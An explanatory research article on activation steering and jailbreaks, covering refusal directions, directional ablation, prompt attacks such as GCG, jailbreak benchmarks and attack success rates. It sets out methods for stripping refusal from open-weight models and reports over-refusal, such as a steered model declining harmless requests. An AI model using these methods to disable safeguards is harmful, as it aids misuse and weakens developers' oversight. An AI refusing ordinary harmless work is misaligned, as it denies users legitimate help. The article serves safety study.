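# Activation steering and jailbreaks: what steering experiments show about the robustness of safety training

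## What are refusal training, jailbreaks and activation steering?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. Safety researchers have applied it mainly to refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request, and have found that a small edit to these numbers can switch refusal off.

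Researchers disagree about whether the ease of removing refusal through steering shows that safety training in general is brittle. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) disabled refusal in 13 chat models by erasing one direction from each model's activations, and wrote that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) warn against treating the ease of steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

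The relevance of steering results depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone typing into a chat window cannot edit activations, so the results matter to that person only if some text has a comparable effect. Someone who has downloaded the model can edit activations directly, and can also remove refusal by retraining the model. Calling refusal "brittle" can therefore mean that it fails when someone edits the model's internals, or that it fails under text an ordinary user can send. Steering experiments directly show that the first kind of failure can happen, but the second needs separate evidence.

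### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. GPT-3 had 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this design that most steering research relies on. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far.

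In steering research, an activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activation can reflect the whole request. After the final layer, the model converts that activation into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

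Each layer passes information to later layers only by adding to the residual stream. Anything a researcher inserts at layer 15 therefore remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, so an edit at a single layer can change a whole reply.

Researchers look for directions in activation space because the individual numbers in an activation have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. The working hypothesis behind this search is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction.

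### Refusal training and prompt attacks

A model trained only on raw text will try to fulfil many harmful requests. Refusal training is the part of later safety training that teaches it to decline them. In the simplest version, developers collect harmful requests with suitable refusals and train the model to imitate the refusals. Preference methods push the model towards the better of two replies.

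The choice of training method makes a large difference. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models by imitation and by preference methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, imitation cut the rate of harmful answers on one set of 420 prompts from 65.5% to 34.3%, and a preference method called ORPO cut it to 1.2%. But on 2,000 prompts from another collection, all written to get around refusal, the ORPO model still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time. It also refused 34.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 6.0% before training.

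Refusal training is vulnerable partly because it teaches a model to sort requests, and people can disguise requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training. When asked in two different wordings for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, o3 answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to depend on the reply, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. Refusal is still one of several acceptable responses, and a polite refusal that offers safe alternatives can get a substantial reward.

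A jailbreak is any attack that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt attack is a jailbreak that works only through the text given to the model. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define the prompt attacker's task as finding, for a harmful goal G, a text P such that a judge decides the model's reply to P fulfils G. Some people search for P by hand, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or translating it into a language with little training data. Others have a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request, or run an optimisation program that looks for a string of characters to append.

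All of these jailbreaks change the text given to a fixed model, whereas steering lets an attacker change the model's activations as it runs and can leave the request exactly as it was.

### White-box and black-box access

The usual terms for an attacker's level of access to a model come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access is full access, which covers the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the levels in between, such as a service that also reveals the probabilities of the next token. Steering changes activations, so it requires white-box access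 or at least a service that will make such changes for the attacker.

Prompt attacks don't fit neatly into the black-box and white-box categories. Anyone with black-box access can send a prompt, but some attack strings are produced by optimisation programs that need gradients, and so white-box access to some model. An attacker can run the search on a downloaded model and then try the resulting text on a closed one. Arditi and colleagues note that it is unclear how well such strings transfer, but an attacker can at least try them through a chat window, which isn't possible with a steering vector.

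A claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every user has white-box access. With other models, access depends on what the company lets its customers do. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, partly because a model that withstands white-box attacks offers stronger assurance than one that has only withstood prompts. However, a model that fails when someone edits its activations can still withstand attacks that use only text.

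### Finding a direction and steering along it

The commonest way to find a steering vector is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at one layer and one token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The sets can be small; Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used 128 prompts of each kind in *What Drives Representation Steering* and describe this as standard. The token position is usually one of the few marker tokens that chat software places between the user's request and the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

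The subtraction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which may not be refusal, so researchers have to test what the resulting vector does. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and every marker position, then kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing little else. The best layer varies from model to model. Cheng and colleagues chose layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. Researchers call the direction of a vector that passes tests of this kind a refusal direction.

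There are two standard ways to use it. Activation addition adds a multiple of the vector to an activation x:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative α towards complying. Researchers typically steer at one layer, for every token.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r̂ for the unit vector, that is, r divided by its own length:

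x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that component from x. Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can write the direction back into the stream.

As a three-dimensional example, suppose the mean activation is (3, 4, 1) on harmful prompts and (0, 0, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4, 0). Its third number is 0 because the two means have the same third number. The length of r is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

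A harmful prompt might have the activation (2, 1, 5). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third number is still 5 because the third entry of r̂ is 0.

The opposite case starts with a harmless prompt whose activation is (1, 0, 2). Adding r with α = 1 gives (4, 4, 2). The component along r̂ rises from 0.6 to 5.6, an increase equal to the length of r, which is also the distance between the harmful and harmless means along this direction.

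Subtracting r and ablating it are different operations, though both can suppress refusal. Subtracting r from (2, 1, 5), which means adding it with α = −1, gives (−1, −3, 5), whose component along r̂ is −3. Ablation sets that component to zero, whatever its starting value. Arditi and colleagues checked how well their edited models still predicted ordinary text, and the results suggest that ablation disrupts the model's other behavior less than subtraction does.

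Some studies steer with sparse autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions, called features, from a long list. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one with 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the sixth layer of Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. They steered by clamping a feature, which means fixing its value regardless of the prompt, and passing the rebuilt activation to the next layer. Clamping one refusal-related feature at 12 raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts on one test set from 58% to 96%. It also raised the refusal rate for safe prompts from 6% to 68% and cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 36%. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text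 on which it is active, and the label may not match the effect of steering with that feature.

### How researchers score an attack

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response judged harmful. The simplest way to judge a response is to search it for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and count the attack as a success if none appears. This is fast and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it can count a reply as a success even when the reply doesn't help the attacker.

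Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies they got were generally vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate replies to 17 jailbreaks from 1 to 5, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than the people did on average and, if anything, tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order (a rank correlation of −0.39).

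Phrase matching can still overstate how often jailbreaks succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a translation attack on three open-weight models and got a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching but 2.7% from a judge model. They also read 50 final replies from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

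Phrase matching can also mislead steering studies. If steering changes the activations too much, the model may produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, so phrase matching can count the output as a successful jailbreak.

The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that takes the request and the reply and classifies whether the reply is harmful. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. Phrase matching agreed with the experts' majority 56.0% of the time and wrongly counted 64.2% of failed jailbreaks as successful. Llama-3-70B, with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time and wrongly counted 11.6% of failed jailbreaks as successful. Many studies now report both kinds of score. For example, Arditi and colleagues report a refusal score based on phrases and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model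 built to detect harmful content.

Judge models also differ in what they count. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, count a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if, say, the code it wrote does not work. They chose this standard to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. StrongREJECT, the scoring method of Souly and colleagues, gives

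score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings for how specific and how convincing the reply is each run from 0 to 1. A willing but useless answer can pass the HarmBench standard and score close to zero here. For the question of whether steering has removed refusal, the HarmBench standard is the more direct measure; for how much help an attacker gets, StrongREJECT is.

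No judge is close to perfect on the hard cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the StrongREJECT method agreed with human labels on 89.5% of one set of replies, and the HarmBench method on 88.3%. On a second set, which left out plain refusals, more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge marked as successes were failures according to the human labels.

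Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, so a rate from one attempt per request is not comparable with a rate from the best of many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each without using any attack. Half of the requests succeeded at least once, as scored by the judge model.

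### The standard test sets

AdvBench, the oldest of the three usual collections, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automated prompt attacks. The paper describes 500 harmful instructions, plus 500 harmful strings for attacks that try to make a model output an exact text. The instructions are widely used but rather repetitive. Souly and colleagues, who count 520 of them, found that a language model had generated them and that 24 ask for instructions for making a bomb.

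HarmBench is larger and more varied. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text only and 110 involving images. The text behaviours include 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 100 that come with background text, which makes the requests too specific for a search engine to answer easily. Mazeika and colleagues also supply a trained classifier to judge the replies. They fix reply length at 512 tokens because they found that length alone could change success rates measured by phrase matching by up to 30%.

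JailbreakBench is the smallest, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, but each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. The pairs let researchers check whether a defence has merely taught a model to refuse anything on a sensitive subject.

The three collections overlap. Chao and colleagues wrote 55% of the JailbreakBench requests and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Steering studies often compute the refusal direction from prompts from those older sources and then test it on JailbreakBench. Arditi and colleagues filtered out the overlap before testing. This was necessary because a direction computed from the test requests could look more general than it is.

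## What did the single-direction experiment find?

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. They had first looked for a refusal circuit, the set of model components that work together to produce a refusal, but found only a rough outline that taught them little. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 blog post that preceded the paper, describes their switch from studying components to studying directions. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate signal, and that this signal makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them.

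Other researchers had already steered refusal. The blog post discusses a 2023 project by Andy Zou and colleagues, in which adding a "harmfulness" direction to the model Vicuna 13B raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. It also discusses work by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, whose steering changed a model's multiple-choice answers but did not get past its refusals in free text. In an exchange collected in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Zou complained that the post had at first left out his project, and pointed to demonstration code that already bypassed refusal by subtracting a direction. The 2024 paper added breadth by applying one method to many models, testing it on free-text replies, and measuring the side effects.

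### Thirteen models and one vector for each

The 13 open-weight chat models come from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). The Gemma and Llama developers used preference methods in safety training, while Arditi and colleagues class Qwen and Yi as aligned by fine-tuning on examples. A result that holds in all five families is therefore unlikely to depend on one company's training method.

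For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful prompts, taken from existing collections such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They computed one vector for each combination of layer and marker token, so a model with 32 layers and five marker tokens had 160 candidates. They chose one candidate using a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, then tested it on requests they had not used to compute or choose it.

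The separate test set matters because the best of 160 candidates would look good on the validation prompts partly by luck. The result covers only the best candidate, so it shows that each model has at least one direction with these effects, not that any difference between harmful and harmless prompts will do. The researchers call their paper an existence proof and say that their extraction method relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best one. The method does not seem to need much data. In the experiments for the blog post, they used 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts and reported that 32 of each also worked well.

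### Erasing the direction and adding it

The first test used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and Llama Guard 2 classified many of the replies as unsafe.

In Llama-3 8B, ablation almost eliminated refusal phrases, but Llama Guard 2 still classified a minority of the replies as safe, so harmful answers rose somewhat less than refusals fell.

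Arditi gives one reason ablation works so well. Activations on most harmless prompts have almost no component along the direction, but on harmful prompts the component is large and positive. Ablation sets the component to zero, which moves harmful prompts to where harmless prompts already are along that direction and hardly moves the harmless ones. Subtracting a fixed vector, by contrast, pushes harmless prompts to a negative value that the model rarely produces on its own.

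In the second test, the researchers tried to induce refusal. They took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models almost never refuse, and added the difference-in-means vector at the one layer it came from, for every token. The models then refused these harmless instructions. In an example from the blog post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that machine learning can be used for malicious purposes. It also refused to explain why gamification, the use of game-like features, matters in education, and warned that it can be addictive.

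The researchers used the same vector in both tests, first removing it to bypass refusal and then adding it to cause refusal. For the paper, they chose the vector partly for its ability to cause refusal, which might make the second result less surprising. But for the earlier *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they chose each direction only for its ability to bypass refusal, and adding it still caused refusals. We wouldn't expect that if removing the vector merely damaged the model.

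### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

The two tests correspond to two causal claims. The direction is necessary for refusal if removing it, while leaving everything else in place, stops the model from refusing. It is sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse even when nothing in the request calls for a refusal.

These claims are causal. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts can differ along a direction that sorts new prompts almost perfectly, even if the model doesn't use that difference. Editing the activations and seeing the reply change shows that the model does use it. A small replication by Leung (2026), *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, added a control. In a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, ablating the difference-in-means direction reduced refusals of harmful requests held back for testing, while ablating a random direction matched for size did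 not.

However, "necessary" and "sufficient" have weaker meanings when they describe an intervention than they do in ordinary speech. "Sufficient" means sufficient at a certain strength and layer, in a model whose other parts are all working normally. Later layers turn the added vector into a refusal, and they may respond to an unusually large vector in a way that they would not respond to anything a real prompt produces.

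The claim that the direction is necessary for refusal needs a similar qualification. Ablation erases the direction everywhere in the model, along with anything else represented along it. The direction might represent that a request is dangerous, while a separate mechanism turns that representation into a refusal. Erasing the direction would then stop refusals and adding it would produce them, as the experiment found. Leung points out that changing refusal with an intervention does not show that the model stores refusal along one axis.

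Gemma's reply about machine learning books fits this alternative fairly well, because the model both declined and described a harmless topic as harmful. The added vector may have conveyed something like danger, which then led to the refusal. Or the model may have begun a refusal and then produced the kind of justification that usually comes next. The two tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

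### The comparison with prompt attacks

Arditi and colleagues also showed that the effect of ablating the direction can be made permanent by changing a model's weights, so whoever runs the model does not need to touch its activations. They used models altered this way to compare their method with prompt attacks on 159 of HarmBench's standard requests.

The main prompt attack in the comparison is GCG, the automated search for an attack string that came with AdvBench. In its most powerful form, it runs a new search for every request. HarmBench specifies that each model should run with its default system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues reported their own method both with this prompt and without it. These are the attack success rates for four of the six models they compared:

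| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, one search per request, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |

On Qwen 7B, removing the direction worked about as well as GCG, and it took one edit for all requests, whereas GCG needed a separate search for each. GCG did better on the Llama-2 models with their system prompt in place. The gap was widest for Llama-2 70B, where removing the direction produced a harmful reply to only 7 of the 159 requests. An attack on a model's internals is therefore not automatically stronger than an attack through text, even though it requires much more access.

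The system prompt had a very large effect on Llama-2 and very little on Qwen. Qwen 7B's drop from 79.2% to 74.8% amounts to seven requests and is in the opposite direction to Llama-2's change. The content of the prompts could explain the difference between the models. Llama-2's default system prompt is long and explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is short and does not mention safety. If so, removing the direction takes away the model's own tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, so a model told to refuse still does.

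Arditi and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen the Llama-2 system prompt, and Qwen's success rates barely changed. So the wording of the prompt cannot explain the gap by itself, and the Llama-2 models must also respond to it differently than Qwen does. Perhaps their training made them obey system prompts more strictly, or perhaps a long safety prompt shifts Llama-2's activations enough that a single direction no longer captures what leads to refusal. The success rates alone are consistent with both explanations.

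The Llama-2 figures limit the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With the direction erased and the system prompt in place, Llama-2 70B still gave no harmful reply to about 96% of requests. Some of those replies may have been harmless for reasons other than refusal, but probably not most, because the same altered model answered 62.9% of the requests harmfully without the system prompt. So, at least in the Llama-2 family, a model can refuse harmful requests without the direction that the experiment identified.

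The relevant column depends on the threat model. Someone who has downloaded Llama-2 can delete the system prompt as easily as they can edit the weights, so the figure that matters for them is 62.9%, not 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues consider HarmBench's rule sensible for judging systems that people can reach only through text, where the user cannot remove the system prompt, but less suitable for attackers with white-box access.

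### Effects on other abilities

The researchers ran the altered models on standard tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, to check whether removing the direction had damaged their other abilities. A badly damaged model refuses less because all its abilities are impaired, so a drop in refusals alongside such damage would be weak evidence about refusal.

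The changes were small. For the largest model in each family, the MMLU score moved by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points, and the GSM8K score rose for some models and fell for others. Most of the differences could be due to chance. Other ways of editing activations can do more damage. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped features in Phi-3 Mini, its MMLU score nearly halved, though they were trying to strengthen refusal rather than remove it.

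The exception was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Removing the direction consistently lowered scores on this test. Among the largest models, the drop ranged from 1.0 point for Llama-2 70B to 3.5 points for Yi 34B. Arditi and colleagues note that others had seen a similar drop after removing safety training by fine-tuning. They suggest that the test's questions are close to ones a model would refuse, because they cover subjects such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

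That is plausible, but it also means that the direction affects more than refusal. A model that correctly answers a question about a conspiracy theory has usually rejected a false premise rather than refused a request. If erasing the direction makes this a little less likely, the direction may carry a more general wariness about dubious content. The name "refusal direction" would again describe its effect in these tests rather than what it represents.

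Standard tests also mostly consist of short questions with a known answer, so a model could score normally on them while its longer replies become worse. The researchers acknowledge that the coherence of a chat model is hard to measure and that each of their metrics is flawed, so they used several.

### From "easy to disable" to "brittle"

Arditi and colleagues do not set out their argument for brittleness formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

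1. In each of 13 chat models, erasing one direction removes most refusals.
2. The edit is cheap and does little other damage. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful replies, and for a model with 70 billion parameters it costs less than $5 of computing.
3. A safeguard that someone can disable so cheaply, with so little damage, is not robust.
4. Therefore current safety fine-tuning is not robust.

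The experiments support the claims about the 13 models and about the cost, except for Llama-2 under its system prompt. The step from "easy to disable from inside" to "not robust" relies on the general principle about safeguards. No experiment in the paper tests that principle, and whether it is true depends on who is attacking.

Refusal training was supposed to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, but a person who has downloaded the weights can make it help for a few dollars. People already knew that fine-tuning on harmful examples could do the same, and the developers of all 13 models had also released the base versions, which never had safety training. Arditi and colleagues cite both facts to argue that publishing their method added little risk. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, has since partly changed his mind. In a comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single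 direction*, he writes that there turned out to be real demand for a method easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and altered models of this kind now circulate widely. He still thinks that people would have produced jailbroken open models anyway.

For someone who can only send text, the argument holds only if some text has a comparable effect. Access to the weights can make a large difference, as it did for Llama-2 7B on HarmBench. When the direction was erased and the system prompt deleted, as an attacker with the weights could do, the model gave harmful replies to 79.9% of requests. A collection of jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded 0.1% of the time against the unaltered model with its system prompt, which is roughly the situation of someone using a chat service.

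The inference still has some support. If refusal depends on one signal, an attacker of any kind has only one thing to suppress, and a text that suppresses it for one request might well suppress it for others. A safeguard made of several independent mechanisms would not have this weakness. The paper's analysis of one attack string in one model gives some evidence that text can act on the signal. In the HarmBench results with default system prompts, the Llama-2 models resisted both the edit and GCG better than Qwen 7B did, which is compatible with a link between the two kinds of weakness. But two model families are far too few to establish such a link, and the pattern could instead reflect how strongly the system prompt affects Llama-2.

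The experiment does not show that safety fine-tuning in particular is brittle, because it does not test whether other trained behaviours are harder to remove. Nanda says in the same comment that, even at the time, it was standard wisdom among researchers that most concepts correspond to a single direction. If that is right, refusal may be easy to remove because of how language models represent nearly everything, and a developer could not fix this just by training on more or better refusals. Releasing weights would be no safer, but the problem would be a general property of models whose internals people can edit, rather than a shortcoming of current safety methods.

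### The limits the researchers state

Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to models they did not test, especially larger, proprietary or later ones. Evidence on later models is mixed. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer open model in each of five pairs and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder. Depending on the pair and the direction-based method, the newer model kept from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more refusal than the older one.

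"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses "refusal direction" as a label for the direction's effect, and says that the direction could just as well represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. The paper doesn't claim to explain how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. Its experiments show that one direction is enough to cause refusal and, in most of the conditions tested, that erasing it is enough to prevent it. The title suggests that no other direction has these effects, but the experiments don't show this, and later studies have found several.

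## Does one direction account for refusal?

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found in each model need not be the only one that controls refusal. To refuse, a model has to identify what the user is asking for, classify it as dangerous and start the reply with words of refusal. Disrupting any of these steps would prevent the refusal, so each step could have its own steering vector that blocks refusal.

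Two dissimilar vectors can also act through the same mechanism. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two unit vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The unit vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is fairly low. But if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding either vector has the same effect, because both raise that coordinate by 0.8. Several effective steering vectors could therefore act through several mechanisms or only one.

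In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) chose among candidate vectors without looking at the model's output. They picked the vector that, when removed, made activations on harmful prompts most similar to those on harmless prompts and, when added, made activations on harmless prompts most similar to those on harmful ones. These directions steered about as well as those chosen by looking for refusal words in the output.

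### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it so that ablating it would suppress refusal and adding it would cause refusal. They also applied a penalty if ablation changed replies to harmless prompts. They used models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

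The optimised vectors removed refusal about as well as difference-in-means vectors and lowered TruthfulQA scores less. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. So part of the loss of truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues observed probably came from their way of finding the direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

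Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A refusal cone contains every mixture of a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis vectors b are perpendicular and have length 1. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is an eighth of three-dimensional space. The amount of each basis vector cannot be negative because subtracting one would weaken refusal. A region counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it controls refusal.

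The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The worst directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions rose, particularly in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the gains stopped at four dimensions.

Perpendicular basis vectors don't necessarily correspond to separate mechanisms. Five perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same axis, so adding any of them would push the activation along that axis. Ablation is a stricter test of whether the mechanisms are separate. If the activation lay entirely along the shared axis, ablating one of the five vectors would reduce its component along that axis by only a fifth. A model whose refusal depended only on that axis should therefore still refuse,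 unless such a small reduction were enough to stop it.

Wollschläger and colleagues checked whether perpendicular directions interfere with each other. They took a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, ablated each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two.

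They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They added a penalty for breaking this rule to their search and still found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Ablating any one of them produced more harmful replies than ablating a random vector, though success fell as they searched for more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better with each one added, and ablating four outperformed ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

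That additive effect is good evidence for more than one mechanism. But the researchers optimised all the vectors towards the same target replies, which they had produced by steering with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Two directions could also leave each other's cosine similarity unchanged and still affect the same component later in the model.

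### Which components carry the effect

Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of refusal vectors through the model and found that different-looking vectors act through largely the same connections. Each connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. They compared steered and unsteered runs and scored each connection by how far it moved the model's predictions towards the steered reply. They then steered the model while holding all but the highest-scoring connections at their unsteered values.

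About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect (900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B). For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also traced two vectors found by training instead of averaging. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found with one vector also carried the effect of the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

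Steering works mainly by changing what attention copies between tokens, and much less by changing which tokens it copies from. Freezing the choice of tokens at its unsteered values weakened steering by 8.83% on average, whereas freezing the copied content weakened it by 64%. Much of each vector is also unnecessary. In Llama 3.2 3B, setting all but 9 of the difference-in-means vector's 3,072 numbers to zero reduced its success rate on one set of harmful prompts by only about 5%. The trained vectors shared more of their important positions with the difference-in-means vector than chance would predict, which helps explain how vectors with low cosine similarity can have similar effects.

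Cheng and colleagues' result means that finding another working vector, even one with a low cosine similarity to the first, is not enough to establish another mechanism. It does not contradict the evidence for independent directions, because they compared vectors applied at the same layer, none of which had been optimised to be independent of the others.

### How many dimensions steering needs

Controlling refusal may require only one of the directions that work. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. Extra dimensions improve control up to that number and add little beyond it. The directions that control refusal could therefore form a five-dimensional cone, yet refusal would have a steering dimensionality of one if any single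 direction in the cone is enough.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three standard statistical methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They added or ablated each set and generated three replies to each of 50 prompts per test. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended behaviour.

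In both models, refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of one. A single direction was enough to suppress refusal, and adding more than one direction to cause refusal worked little better than adding one. Several different directions worked about equally well on their own, which is consistent with Wollschläger's results.

The outcome was different when the refusal was unrelated to harm. The prompt told the model to refuse every request, and it declined to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. The researchers computed new directions from refusing and cooperative replies to the same harmless questions, but even five directions did not give reliable control. Ablating them did not suppress refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the model's behaviour but also made many replies incoherent. The direction from harmful prompts had little effect on these refusals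 either.

With an instruction to refuse only harmful requests, however, ablating one direction still suppressed refusal. This makes it harder to explain why Llama-2 kept refusing under its safety prompt in the single-direction experiment. The explanation may be specific to Llama-2. Wang and colleagues also ablated directions only in the middle third of the layers, while Arditi and colleagues ablated them in every layer. Ablating in every layer might have had more effect on the general refusals.

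### Refusing for other reasons

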